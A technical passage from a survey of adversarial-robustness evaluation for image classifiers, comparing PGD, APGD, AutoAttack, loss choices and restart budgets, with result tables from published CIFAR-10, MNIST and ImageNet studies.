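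| Starting points | Gradients per surviving image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 52.23% |
| 5 | 200 | 51.94% |
| 10 | 400 | 51.86% |
| 20 | 800 | 51.82% |

Assuming the test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the last ten runs together broke four more images. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, found similarly small gains with APGD, the form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On 17 robust models for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using five starting points instead of one broke between 0.07% and 0.36% more of the images. For another model, they report 22 minutes for five runs and just under seven for one. The time rose about threefold rather than fivefold, presumably because later runs can skip the images that earlier ones have broken.

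The largest effect was on the network that Hendrycks and colleagues trained. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, reduced its accuracy to 52.9% with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, compared with 57.2% for 100 steps and no restarts. The attack with restarts computed up to 100,000 gradients for each image that survived.

The two figures are not quite comparable, because Mosbach used a subset of 1,000 test images. Accuracy on a sample that size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so some of the 4.3-point drop may be chance. Some of it is probably real, because the network's accuracy was 54.92% when Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the full test set. That is 2.3 points below the result without restarts, so the single run had failed on a good number of breakable images.

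This network's accuracy was still 57.13% under PGD with five starting points and steps of $\varepsilon/4$. If five runs barely lower accuracy but a thousand lower it noticeably, many of the remaining images must have a very small $p$, the chance that a single run succeeds. An image with $p = 0.001$ has a 0.5% chance of being broken within five runs and a 63% chance within a thousand.

### Momentum

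On a jagged loss surface, the gradient can change direction at every step, and an attack that follows it makes little progress. Dong and colleagues (2018) addressed this by adding momentum to iterated FGSM. Their attack keeps a running total $m$ of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total. With the projection written in, the update is

$$m^{t+1}=\mu\, m^{t}+\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\rVert_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(m^{t+1})\right).$$

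The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total to keep, and with $\mu = 0$ the attack is ordinary PGD. The division rescales each gradient so that the absolute values of its entries sum to 1, which stops a single large gradient from dominating the total. If a pixel's gradient entry keeps switching sign, its contributions largely cancel, but if it is positive most of the time, the total stays positive and the pixel value keeps rising. Momentum requires no extra gradients, only memory for one more array the size of the image.

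APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced, applies momentum to the image's movement instead of to the gradient. It first takes an ordinary PGD step of size $\eta$ to a provisional point $z$, then combines that step with the previous movement:

$$z^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\eta\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\right),$$

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+0.75\,(z^{t+1}-x^t)+0.25\,(x^t-x^{t-1})\right).$$

Suppose a pixel value has just moved from 104 to 106, its gradient entry is now negative, and the step size is 2. Plain PGD would move it back to 104, which is how a two-step cycle begins. APGD moves it by 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −1, to 105, a value that PGD would have skipped.

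### How APGD chooses its step size

APGD starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and halves it when progress stalls. The evaluator sets only the number of steps, which determines when the algorithm checks its progress. The first check comes after 22% of the steps. The gap between checks then shrinks by three percentage points each time, to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

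At each check, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

For example, at least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss for the step size to stay at $2\varepsilon$. The other condition catches runs where the loss cycles up and down, so most steps may raise it without reaching a new high. Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

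The checks depend on the planned length of the run, so a longer run spends more steps exploring. Croce and Hein plotted the loss for budgets between 25 and 1,000 steps. With a larger budget, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. Runs with a fixed step size tended to level off at a lower loss, whatever the step size.

### How much do momentum and APGD add?

Croce and Hein compared six fixed-step versions of PGD with APGD on 43 models that defend against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, giving every attack 100 steps from each of five starting points. With the cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step version overall used momentum and steps of $\varepsilon/4$, and it reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for APGD. APGD beat all six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 models, and most of the models on which it did worse seem to mask their gradients.

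The average includes many defences that are hard to attack for unusual reasons. On ordinary adversarially trained networks the differences are smaller, as these accuracies show:

| Network | PGD, step $\varepsilon/4$ | PGD, step $2\varepsilon$ | Momentum, step $\varepsilon/4$ | Momentum, step $2\varepsilon$ | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 57.13% | 57.88% | 57.14% | 57.13% | 57.00% |
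| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.81% | 44.99% | 44.56% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.88% | 91.97% | 90.29% | 91.03% | 89.40% |

On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models, adding momentum to steps of $\varepsilon/4$ never lowered accuracy by more than 0.14 points. APGD lowered it by a further 0.02 to 0.72 points, about 0.2 on average. Momentum is more useful for guarding against a bad step size. At a step size of $2\varepsilon$, it recovered most of the effectiveness that plain PGD had lost on both CIFAR-10 networks in the table. The gains are larger on MNIST, where APGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by about 1.5 points more than plain PGD did.

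Yamamura and colleagues replaced APGD's momentum with a rule from the conjugate gradient method, a classical optimisation technique. Their attack, ACG, steps along the sign of

$$s^{t}=g^{t}+\beta^{t}s^{t-1},$$

where $g^t$ is the current gradient and $s^{t-1}$ the previous direction. The weight $\beta^t$ is like $\mu$ in the method of Dong and colleagues, but the attack recalculates it at every step from the last two gradients, and it can be negative. On about three quarters of 64 robust models, one run of ACG broke at least as many images as five runs of APGD, at nearly the same cost per step. ACG moved further between steps and switched more often from one wrong class to another. With five runs each on the CIFAR-100 models, however, ACG's largest lead was 1.01 points and on one model it was slightly behind, so even a better search rule changed the measured accuracy only a little.

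### Is plain PGD as good as APGD?

Doldo and colleagues argue that fixed-step PGD is "often a more powerful attack than APGD". They compared the two on seven models, allowing up to 500 steps per image. PGD appeared stronger by 7 to 11 points on four of them.

Those four results are hard to accept. Doldo and colleagues report that APGD left one model, trained with extra unlabelled images, with 69.35% accuracy. Croce and Hein attacked the same model with APGD, using the same loss, number of steps and number of starting points, and reduced its accuracy to 61.47%. The two teams' results for fixed-step PGD agree closely, at 62.02% and 61.86%. The most likely explanation is that Doldo and colleagues ran APGD incorrectly, and the same error may have caused the other three large gaps.

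On the remaining three models, the two attacks differed by at most 1.3 points, and APGD was stronger on two. This fits the results of Croce and Hein, where the attacks were also close on most adversarially trained networks. The evidence supports the claim that fixed-step PGD often comes close to APGD, but not that PGD usually beats APGD.

Doldo and colleagues also point out that the original comparison wasted some of PGD's steps. PGD had 100 steps from each of five starting points, so a run that began to cycle after 40 steps gained nothing from the other 60. An evaluator who detects the cycle can jump to a new random start and fit more runs into the same budget. Jumping lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with stopping at the first cycle, so the original comparison was probably only slightly unfair to PGD.

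### Starting points that differ in the output

Two random starting points can differ in thousands of pixel values and still get almost the same class scores from the model. Attacks that start from them may then approach the same wrong class and fail in the same way. Antoniou and colleagues credit this observation to Tashiro and colleagues (2020), who proposed output-diversified initialisation as a remedy.

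Before each run, the attacker draws a random weight $w_i$ for every class $i$ and takes a few PGD steps to raise

$$\sum_i w_i\, z_i(x),$$

where $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$. If the draw gives "truck" a large positive weight and "cat" a large negative one, the starting image moves towards "truck" and away from "cat". The attack then switches to its usual loss. The next run draws new weights and starts somewhere that the model sees differently. In the restart formula, the aim is to raise $p$ for the hard images so that fewer runs are needed. The cost is only the few extra steps at the start of each run.

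A later method, by Liu and colleagues, starts with random weights and then favours output directions that have already led to errors. Both methods should help most when ordinary restarts keep approaching the same class, and least when they already spread out across classes. ACG's results give this idea some indirect support, since that attack also did better when it tried more of the wrong classes.

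### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator can afford $B$ gradients for each surviving image. Runs of $N$ steps leave room for $B/N$ starting points. If a run of that length succeeds with probability $p(N)$, the attack breaks the image with probability

$$1-\left(1-p(N)\right)^{B/N}.$$

A longer run is worth its cost only if it raises $p(N)$ enough to make up for having fewer runs. Here is an invented example with 1,000 gradients:

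| Division | Chance of success per run | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 runs of 20 steps | 1% | 39% |
| 10 runs of 100 steps | 8% | 57% |
| 1 run of 1,000 steps | 10% | 10% |

The 20-step runs end too early, and the single long run spends most of its steps after it can no longer improve. The best run length is usually near the point where the loss stops rising.

Measurements on real networks show that both restarts and longer runs can waste computation. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, ten runs of 20 steps left 45.21% accuracy, while one run of 100 steps left 45.29% with half as many gradients. On the network of Mahdi and colleagues, a 40-step run had nearly converged, so restarts were the better use of further computation. One run of 200 steps left 52.13% accuracy, while five runs of 40 steps left 51.94% with the same number of gradients. Even a single run of 1,000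 steps was less effective than those five runs.

For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, a sensible plan is to start with one run of about 100 steps, using either APGD or fixed-step PGD with a step size near $\varepsilon/4$, and set aside every image it breaks. The rest of the compute can go to new starting points for the remaining images. With fixed-step PGD, cycle detection can end each run when it stops making progress. APGD's run length must be set in advance because the timing of its checks depends on it, so any extra compute should go to new runs rather than to extending an old one.

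## How close does PGD come to the true robustness of adversarially trained models?

Restarts give an attack more chances to reach a high loss, but the loss is only a proxy for misclassification. If an attack maximises the wrong loss, or one whose gradient has vanished, every restart can fail for the same reason. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for PGD, has this kind of weakness, and a model's designer can trigger it unintentionally.

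### How large logits stall cross-entropy

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss adds up one term for each wrong class, weighted by the probability that the model gives that class:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x\left(z_i-z_y\right).$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $p_i$ is the probability computed from it, and $y$ is the true class. Suppose there are two classes and the true class's logit is 5 higher than the other's. The wrong class then has a probability of about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, and the gradient is small but usable.

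Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the label the model gives to any image, so its robust accuracy stays the same. But the lead is now 500, and the wrong class has a probability near $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$. Networks usually run in single precision, a number format that can't hold positive values below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores this probability as 0 and the whole gradient becomes zero. PGD then leaves the image where it started, and restarting from another point with a similar lead won't help.

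Less extreme scaling can remove part of the gradient. When the true class's logit leads by 50, the computer can still store the wrong-class probability, about $10^{-22}$, but it rounds the true-class probability $p_y$ to exactly 1. Software usually computes the weight on the true class's logit as $p_y-1$, which is then zero, so the gradient keeps the term for raising the wrong class's logit but loses the term for lowering the true class's.

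Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence that controls a network's level sets (the surfaces on which its output is constant). Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. In a separate comparison with the same number of steps and restarts, the model's accuracy was 78.94% under PGD with cross-entropy and 40.28% under PGD with the margin loss.

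### Losses that don't depend on confidence

The gradient of the margin loss (the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit) contains no probabilities, so multiplying the logits by 100 makes the gradient 100 times larger and leaves its sign alone. Croce and Hein point out that the loss itself still changes with the scale, so a designer could in principle defeat it with an extreme enough factor. They therefore proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss:

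$$L_{\text{DLR}}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest. If the true class has a logit of 8 and the next two classes have 6 and 3, the loss is −(8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = −0.4. It is still −0.4 if we multiply all the logits by 100 or add 5 to each of them. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive only when it is wrong.

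Both losses follow whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, which can lead the attack to the wrong place. Suppose "cat" starts just behind the true class but can never overtake it within the budget, while "dog" starts further back and could. An attack that follows the leading wrong class may spend the whole run on "cat". The multi-targeted attack, which Gowal and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids this by maximising $z_t-z_y$ separately for each wrong class $t$. In principle this doesn't change the answer, because

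$$\max_{\delta}\ \max_{t\neq y}\,(z_t-z_y)=\max_{t\neq y}\ \max_{\delta}\,(z_t-z_y).$$

Nine separate PGD searches can find errors that one search misses, because PGD is an imperfect optimiser. A perfect optimiser would reach the same maximum either way.

The DLR loss needs a small change before it can target a class. If the target has the third-highest logit, the numerator and denominator of the original ratio are equal and the loss stays at −1. Croce and Hein's targeted version replaces the third-highest logit, $z_{(3)}$, in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest.

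### What AutoAttack runs

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for one run of 100 steps.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for one run of 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10 that means every wrong class.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, with 100 steps for each of the same nine classes.
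- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, and gets 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. One of them, Square Attack, is included mainly for models with useless gradients, since it doesn't need gradients. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it finds the worst case. They ran it on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

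### The gap on adversarially trained models

Croce and Hein's tables let readers separate the effects of the optimiser, the loss and the choice of target. The table below covers ten CIFAR-10 models. Three were trained with fairly standard PGD training, namely the network of Mądry and colleagues, a ResNet-50, and a model from a study of overfitting. Two were trained with extra unlabelled images, and one is the pre-trained network of Hendrycks and colleagues. Three come from methods that reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. The last uses TRADES, a training loss that also penalises differences between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images.

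Croce and Hein ran PGD for 100 steps from each of five starting points, with a step size of $\varepsilon/4$. The budget $\varepsilon$ was 8/255, except for TRADES, where it was 0.031. The "reported" figures come from the models' designers, who used various attacks and sometimes only part of the test set.

| Model | Reported | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
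|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.83% | 45.82% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| ResNet-50 | 53.29% | 51.90% | 52.17% | 49.32% | 49.25% |
| Overfitting study | 58% | 56.82% | 55.21% | 53.43% | 53.42% |
| Unlabelled images, 28 layers | 62.5% | 61.86% | 60.72% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Unlabelled images, 106 layers | 56.30% | 60.72% | 61.85% | 56.27% | 56.03% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 57.4% | 57.13% | 56.42% | 54.94% | 54.92% |
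| Cheaper training: "free" | 46.19% | 45.60% | 45.93% | 41.64% | 41.47% |
| Cheaper training: "fast" | 46.06% | 45.93% | 45.94% | 43.22% | 43.21% |
| Cheaper training: "propagate once" | 47.98% | 46.08% | 47.09% | 44.85% | 44.83% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.24% | 54.06% | 53.10% | 53.08% |

Accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy is 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, and 2.6 points higher on average. PGD finds adversarial examples for 85% to 98% as many images as AutoAttack does.

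A better optimiser closes only a little of the gap. With the same loss, steps and restarts as PGD, APGD still gives a robust accuracy 2.1 points above AutoAttack's on average. Changing the loss alone helps even less. PGD with the margin loss averages 2.5 points above AutoAttack, and APGD with the untargeted DLR loss averages 2.7. But when APGD targets each wrong class in turn, the average gap falls to 0.08 points and the largest is 0.24.

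That comparison isn't quite fair, because the targeted attack computes up to 900 gradients per image and the others up to 500. The extra computation probably explains little of the difference, because in the *MemLoss* restart tests described in the previous section, going from five starting points to ten lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points.

Another projected gradient attack can find nearly everything that AutoAttack finds and ordinary PGD misses on these models. FAB and Square Attack add at most a quarter of a point. This supports treating PGD as an adaptive attack on adversarial training if the evaluator runs it against each wrong class, but not if they take the usual shortcut of using one untargeted loss.

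A second source of error in the "reported" column is badly run PGD. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack's result is 3.0 points below the reported figure, and a proper run of ordinary PGD accounts for 2.2 of those points. For the network of Hendrycks and colleagues, ordinary PGD accounts for only 0.3 of the 2.5 points. For the 106-layer model, the reported figure is instead 4.4 points below the PGD rerun, presumably because its designers used a stronger attack. AutoAttack's result is lower than the reported figure for every model except that of Qin and colleagues. They had used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, probably 20 for each wrong class, and their 52.81% is 0.03 points below AutoAttack's result.

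The gap also varies enough between models to change their ranking. Under PGD with cross-entropy, the "free" and "fast" models look slightly more robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues, but under AutoAttack they are less robust by 2.6 and 0.8 points, respectively. A difference of one or two points under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that one model is more robust than another.

### Other datasets and norms

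The evidence is mixed on whether the gap between PGD and AutoAttack is larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. It might be, because an untargeted attack has more wrong classes to choose badly among. For a CIFAR-100 model trained by the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, robust accuracy is 32.91% under PGD with cross-entropy and 28.42% under AutoAttack, twice the gap on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-100 model from the overfitting study has a gap of 1.6 points, about half that of the same study's CIFAR-10 model. For an ImageNet model at 4/255, robust accuracy on 1,000 images is 31.4% under PGD and 27.6% under AutoAttack.

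The gaps are smaller for CIFAR-10 models that defend against $\ell_2$ changes. Even a single run of APGD with cross-entropy comes within 0.1 to 1.8 points of AutoAttack on the five that Croce and Hein tested.

MNIST is an exception to the claim that better gradient attacks are enough. On the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD leaves 90.88% accuracy, APGD with targeted DLR leaves 90.57%, and Square Attack leaves 88.56%. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models in the study. As described earlier, the first layer of the Mądry network hides some gradients, which would favour an attack that doesn't use them.

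### The gap on other kinds of defence

For defences that work in other ways, PGD can be wrong by tens of points. Croce and Hein ran it with the same settings on these CIFAR-10 models:

| Defence | Reported | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the usual training loss | 31.4% | 85.73% | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| Control of level sets | 43.17% | 78.94% | 40.28% | 40.22% |
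| k-WTA | 52.4% | 36.03% | 35.53% | 18.50% |
| Restriction of the network's hidden space | 32.32% | 13.79% | 14.75% | 0.28% |

In the top two rows, PGD overestimated robustness only because it used cross-entropy, and changing the loss brings it within about half a point of AutoAttack. k-WTA's output jumps as the image changes, so every loss has bad gradients. Most of AutoAttack's success on k-WTA came from Square Attack. With twice the queries and ten restarts, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images, and an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand had lowered it to 0.16% on an adversarially trained k-WTA network. AutoAttack's score can therefore also be far above the true robustness when the defence isn't adversarial training.

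More recently, *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compared two ways of training CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture to keep images far from the decision boundary. Their simple method estimates that distance by dividing the gap between two logits by the size of the gap's gradient. The more complex method, DyART, uses FAB to find a point on a smoothed version of the boundary and pushes the boundary away, so DyART is much more similar to adversarial training than the simple method is.

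The best version of the simple method kept 49.26% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but only 0.13% under AutoAttack. The best DyART model kept 33.52% and 33.24% under the same two attacks. Anyone who ran only APGD with cross-entropy would have wrongly concluded that the simple method was more robust by about 16 points. Brooks and colleagues don't diagnose the failure, but the scaling problem is a plausible cause. The simple method treats the gradient's size as a constant during training, so the network can lower its loss by making its logits larger without moving the boundary.

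Even a good training method can leave a large gap between a model's accuracy under APGD and under AutoAttack. The DyART model that Brooks and colleagues selected for its clean accuracy had 18.77% accuracy under APGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack.

### Have newer models changed the picture?

AutoAttack has become the standard test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank robust models. Many papers still report PGD results as well, so readers can follow the gap between the two over time.

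*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight adversarial training methods using the same architecture. These are the CIFAR-10 results for four of them, with perturbations of up to 8/255. C&W is a margin-loss attack by Carlini and Wagner.

| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
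| MART | 56.25% | 55.45% | 52.26% | 50.67% |
| AWP | 57.80% | 57.07% | 54.82% | 51.90% |
| UIAT | 58.66% | 58.05% | 54.11% | 52.17% |
| HICAT | 61.87% | 61.11% | 56.59% | 54.56% |

Across all eight methods, accuracy under 50-step PGD is higher than under AutoAttack by 3.8 to 6.8 points on CIFAR-10, 4.3 to 5.5 on CIFAR-100, and 3.6 to 4.4 on ImageNet. Increasing PGD from 10 steps to 50 lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by only about one point, while the C&W attack closes 42% to 69% of the remaining gap. This again suggests that the main problem is PGD's objective rather than the number of steps.

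These gaps are larger than those for the ten older models. Part of the reason may be that the PGD attack was weaker than Croce and Hein's, which used 100 steps and five starting points. The training methods may also contribute. Several of the newer ones add terms that act directly on the logits, and the two with the highest PGD scores, HICAT and its predecessor DHAT, also have the largest gaps on CIFAR-10.

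The eight methods rank in almost the same order under 50-step PGD and AutoAttack, with only two neighbours changing places. But progress looks larger under PGD than it does under AutoAttack. HICAT, which Luo and colleagues propose, leads MART by 5.7 points under PGD and by 3.9 under AutoAttack.

### Is AutoAttack itself close to the worst case?

All these gaps compare PGD with AutoAttack. If AutoAttack misses many adversarial examples, PGD overestimates robust accuracy by more than the tables show. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested for this by building ensembles of minimum-norm attacks to compare with AutoAttack. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, so it estimates robust accuracy at every budget at once. If $d(x)$ is the smallest successful change it finds for image $x$, the estimate at budget $\varepsilon$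 is the share of images with $d(x)>\varepsilon$.

A greedy algorithm chose the attacks. It started with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gave more computation to the attack with the largest improvement per added query, measured on 17 robust models. The largest version for $\ell_\infty$ combines three methods, including one adapted from APGD, and uses up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. AutoAttack averages up to about 6,700 passes per image on the same models, because it can stop attacking an image once the model misclassifies it.

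Scionis and colleagues then compared this ensemble with AutoAttack on 30 models, many of them from RobustBench, using 1,000 images each. Under the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 13 models. Its largest improvement was 0.2 percentage points (two images) on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 (five images) on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 models tested kept 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the ensemble fooled them on no more images than AutoAttack did.

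AutoAttack did worse when Scionis and colleagues tested models against $\ell_2$ changes. It left one ImageNet model with 20.3% accuracy, while the new ensemble left it with 15.5%, but that model was trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On the four CIFAR-10 models in the set that were trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, the two ensembles' results were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. AutoAttack's robustness estimates seem to be tightest for the kind of change a model was trained on, which is also the kind its designers make claims about.

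The agreement is reassuring, but every attack in the new ensembles uses gradients, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, and one is related to APGD. If a model's adversarial examples were hard for gradient attacks in general to find, both ensembles could miss them, apart from any that Square Attack found.

### Comparison with proofs

Only a proof can rule out examples that every attack has missed. For a small ReLU network, one way to get an exact answer is mixed-integer programming, which gives each unit a switch $s$ that is either 0 or 1. If a unit's input $a$ must lie between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, four inequalities describe its output $b$ exactly:

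$$b\ge 0,\qquad b\ge a,\qquad b\le u\,s,\qquad b\le a-l\,(1-s).$$

With $s=1$ they force $b=a$, and with $s=0$ they force $b=0$. The solver then maximizes $z_i-z_y$ within the budget for each wrong class $i$. If all the maxima are negative, the image has no adversarial example within the budget. To avoid trying every combination of switches, the solver uses branch and bound. It fixes a few switches, lets the others take fractional values to get a quick upper bound, and discards the branch if that bound is negative.

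This takes too long for most networks, but a proven lower bound is nearly as useful when it lies close to the result of the best attack. Croce and Hein's study includes one such case, an MNIST network from 2020 whose designers trained it to make its robustness easy to prove. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.3, the results were:

| Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attack reported by the designers | 96.38% |
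| PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps, 5 starts | 95.23% |
| APGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps, 5 starts | 94.58% |
| AutoAttack | 93.96% |
| Proven lower bound | 93.32% |

The true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, with 64 of the 10,000 test images still undecided, so AutoAttack is at most 0.64 points too high. PGD is 1.3 to 1.9 points too high. That sounds small only because the network is so robust. Between 442 and 506 of the images that the network classifies correctly have an adversarial example within the budget, and PGD found one for 315, so it missed between 29% and 38% of them.

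This result only partly carries over to large adversarially trained models. It confirms that AutoAttack can come very close to a model's true robustness and that PGD can be measurably further off. The sizes of the errors probably don't transfer, because certified training may shape a network's gradients differently from PGD training, and because Square Attack alone produced nearly all of AutoAttack's effect here, reducing accuracy to 93.97%.

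For a large CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation budget of 8/255, there is usually no useful proven bound. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that models with provable robustness could not yet compete with adversarial training at budgets that large. The evidence for AutoAttack's figures on these networks is that different attacks, some using far more computation, reach nearly the same accuracy, and that measurements suggest the loss surface is too smooth to hide many more adversarial examples. On that evidence, cross-entropy PGD with several restarts overestimates the robustness of a typical adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by one to five points, and a version that targets each wrong class overestimates it by a few tenths of a point. Both figures are minimum errors, because any adversarial example that AutoAttack also missed would add to them.

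## Which adversarially trained models need more than PGD?

The first tests of some adversarially trained models overestimate their robustness by 20 to 80 percentage points. The attack needed to reveal the error depends on its cause. PGD with more steps, larger steps or more starting points breaks some of these models. Others break only when PGD maximises a different loss. A few have an extra component, such as additional outputs or random preprocessing, that the attack must take into account.

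### More PGD is enough

The cheapest form of adversarial training makes each training example with a single FGSM step. As Mądry and colleagues found, such a network can classify FGSM examples almost perfectly and still fail completely against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, studied when this happens. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several attacks and tested them at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points:

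| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

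Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network is fairly robust for much of its training, then loses all its accuracy under PGD within a couple of passes through the data, even on the training images. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the failure, since the two networks that failed completely were about as accurate on unaltered images as the best of the others.

Wong and colleagues think the cause may be a lack of variety in the training examples. An FGSM step from the original image changes each pixel value by exactly $\varepsilon$ or not at all, so the network may learn to resist only those changes. When they ran PGD on a failed network, it tended to find changes between 0 and $\varepsilon$. With a random start and a step of $\varepsilon$, about half the pixel values end at the limit and the rest fall short by varying amounts. A step of $2\varepsilon$ moves every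 value to the limit wherever it started, and the failure returns.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) concludes that variety is not crucial. It argues that a random start helps by making the average change smaller, since the gradient predicts the loss more accurately over a short distance. With a step of $\varepsilon$, the change's typical $\ell_2$ length is about 82% of FGSM's. The failure at $2\varepsilon$ fits both explanations, because a change that takes every pixel value to its limit is also as long as the budget allows.

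Random starts don't reliably prevent this failure. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* found that they stop working at larger perturbation budgets, and in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) they only delayed the failure from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the training method whether a network has failed in this way, but it is easy to test, and Wong and colleagues needed only five steps of PGD on one small batch of training images.

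When one-step training works, the robustness seems real. A small MNIST network that Wong and colleagues trained this way kept 97.53% accuracy under PGD at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, and 96.8% under exact verification.

#### Logit pairing

Logit pairing takes far more PGD to expose. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed a penalty for giving two images different logits. In the adversarial version, the two images are an original and an attacked copy of it, and the trainer minimises

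$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,D\left(z(x),\,z(x+\delta^*)\right).$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the change that the training attack found, $D$ is the distance between the two sets of logits, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) points out two differences from ordinary adversarial training. The first term of the loss is computed on the original image instead of the attacked one, and the training attack targets a particular wrong label instead of maximizing the loss. A network could therefore lower the penalty by making that attack fail, without becoming robust.

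Adversarial logit pairing had a claimed accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet against targeted attacks at $\varepsilon$ = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. The original test code ran PGD for 20 steps. Engstrom and colleagues found that 100 steps lowered accuracy significantly, and that up to 1,000 steps lowered it to 0.6%, with the attack producing its target label on 98.6% of images. Plots of the loss around some images showed a bumpier surface than for an undefended network, and PGD generally took longer to converge.

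The designers accepted this result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. Engstrom and colleagues had therefore broken the public model, but not necessarily the one behind the 27.9%. The only model they tested also used clean images for its main training loss, whereas the designers mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, filled much of this gap by training their own models with several versions of the method. One version, logit squeezing, uses no adversarial examples and simply penalises large logits. They also tested a second public model, which the designers had adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These are some of the accuracies, each measured on 1,000 images:

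| Model | Short run | Longer run, larger steps | The same, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training with pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, public pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training with pairing | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

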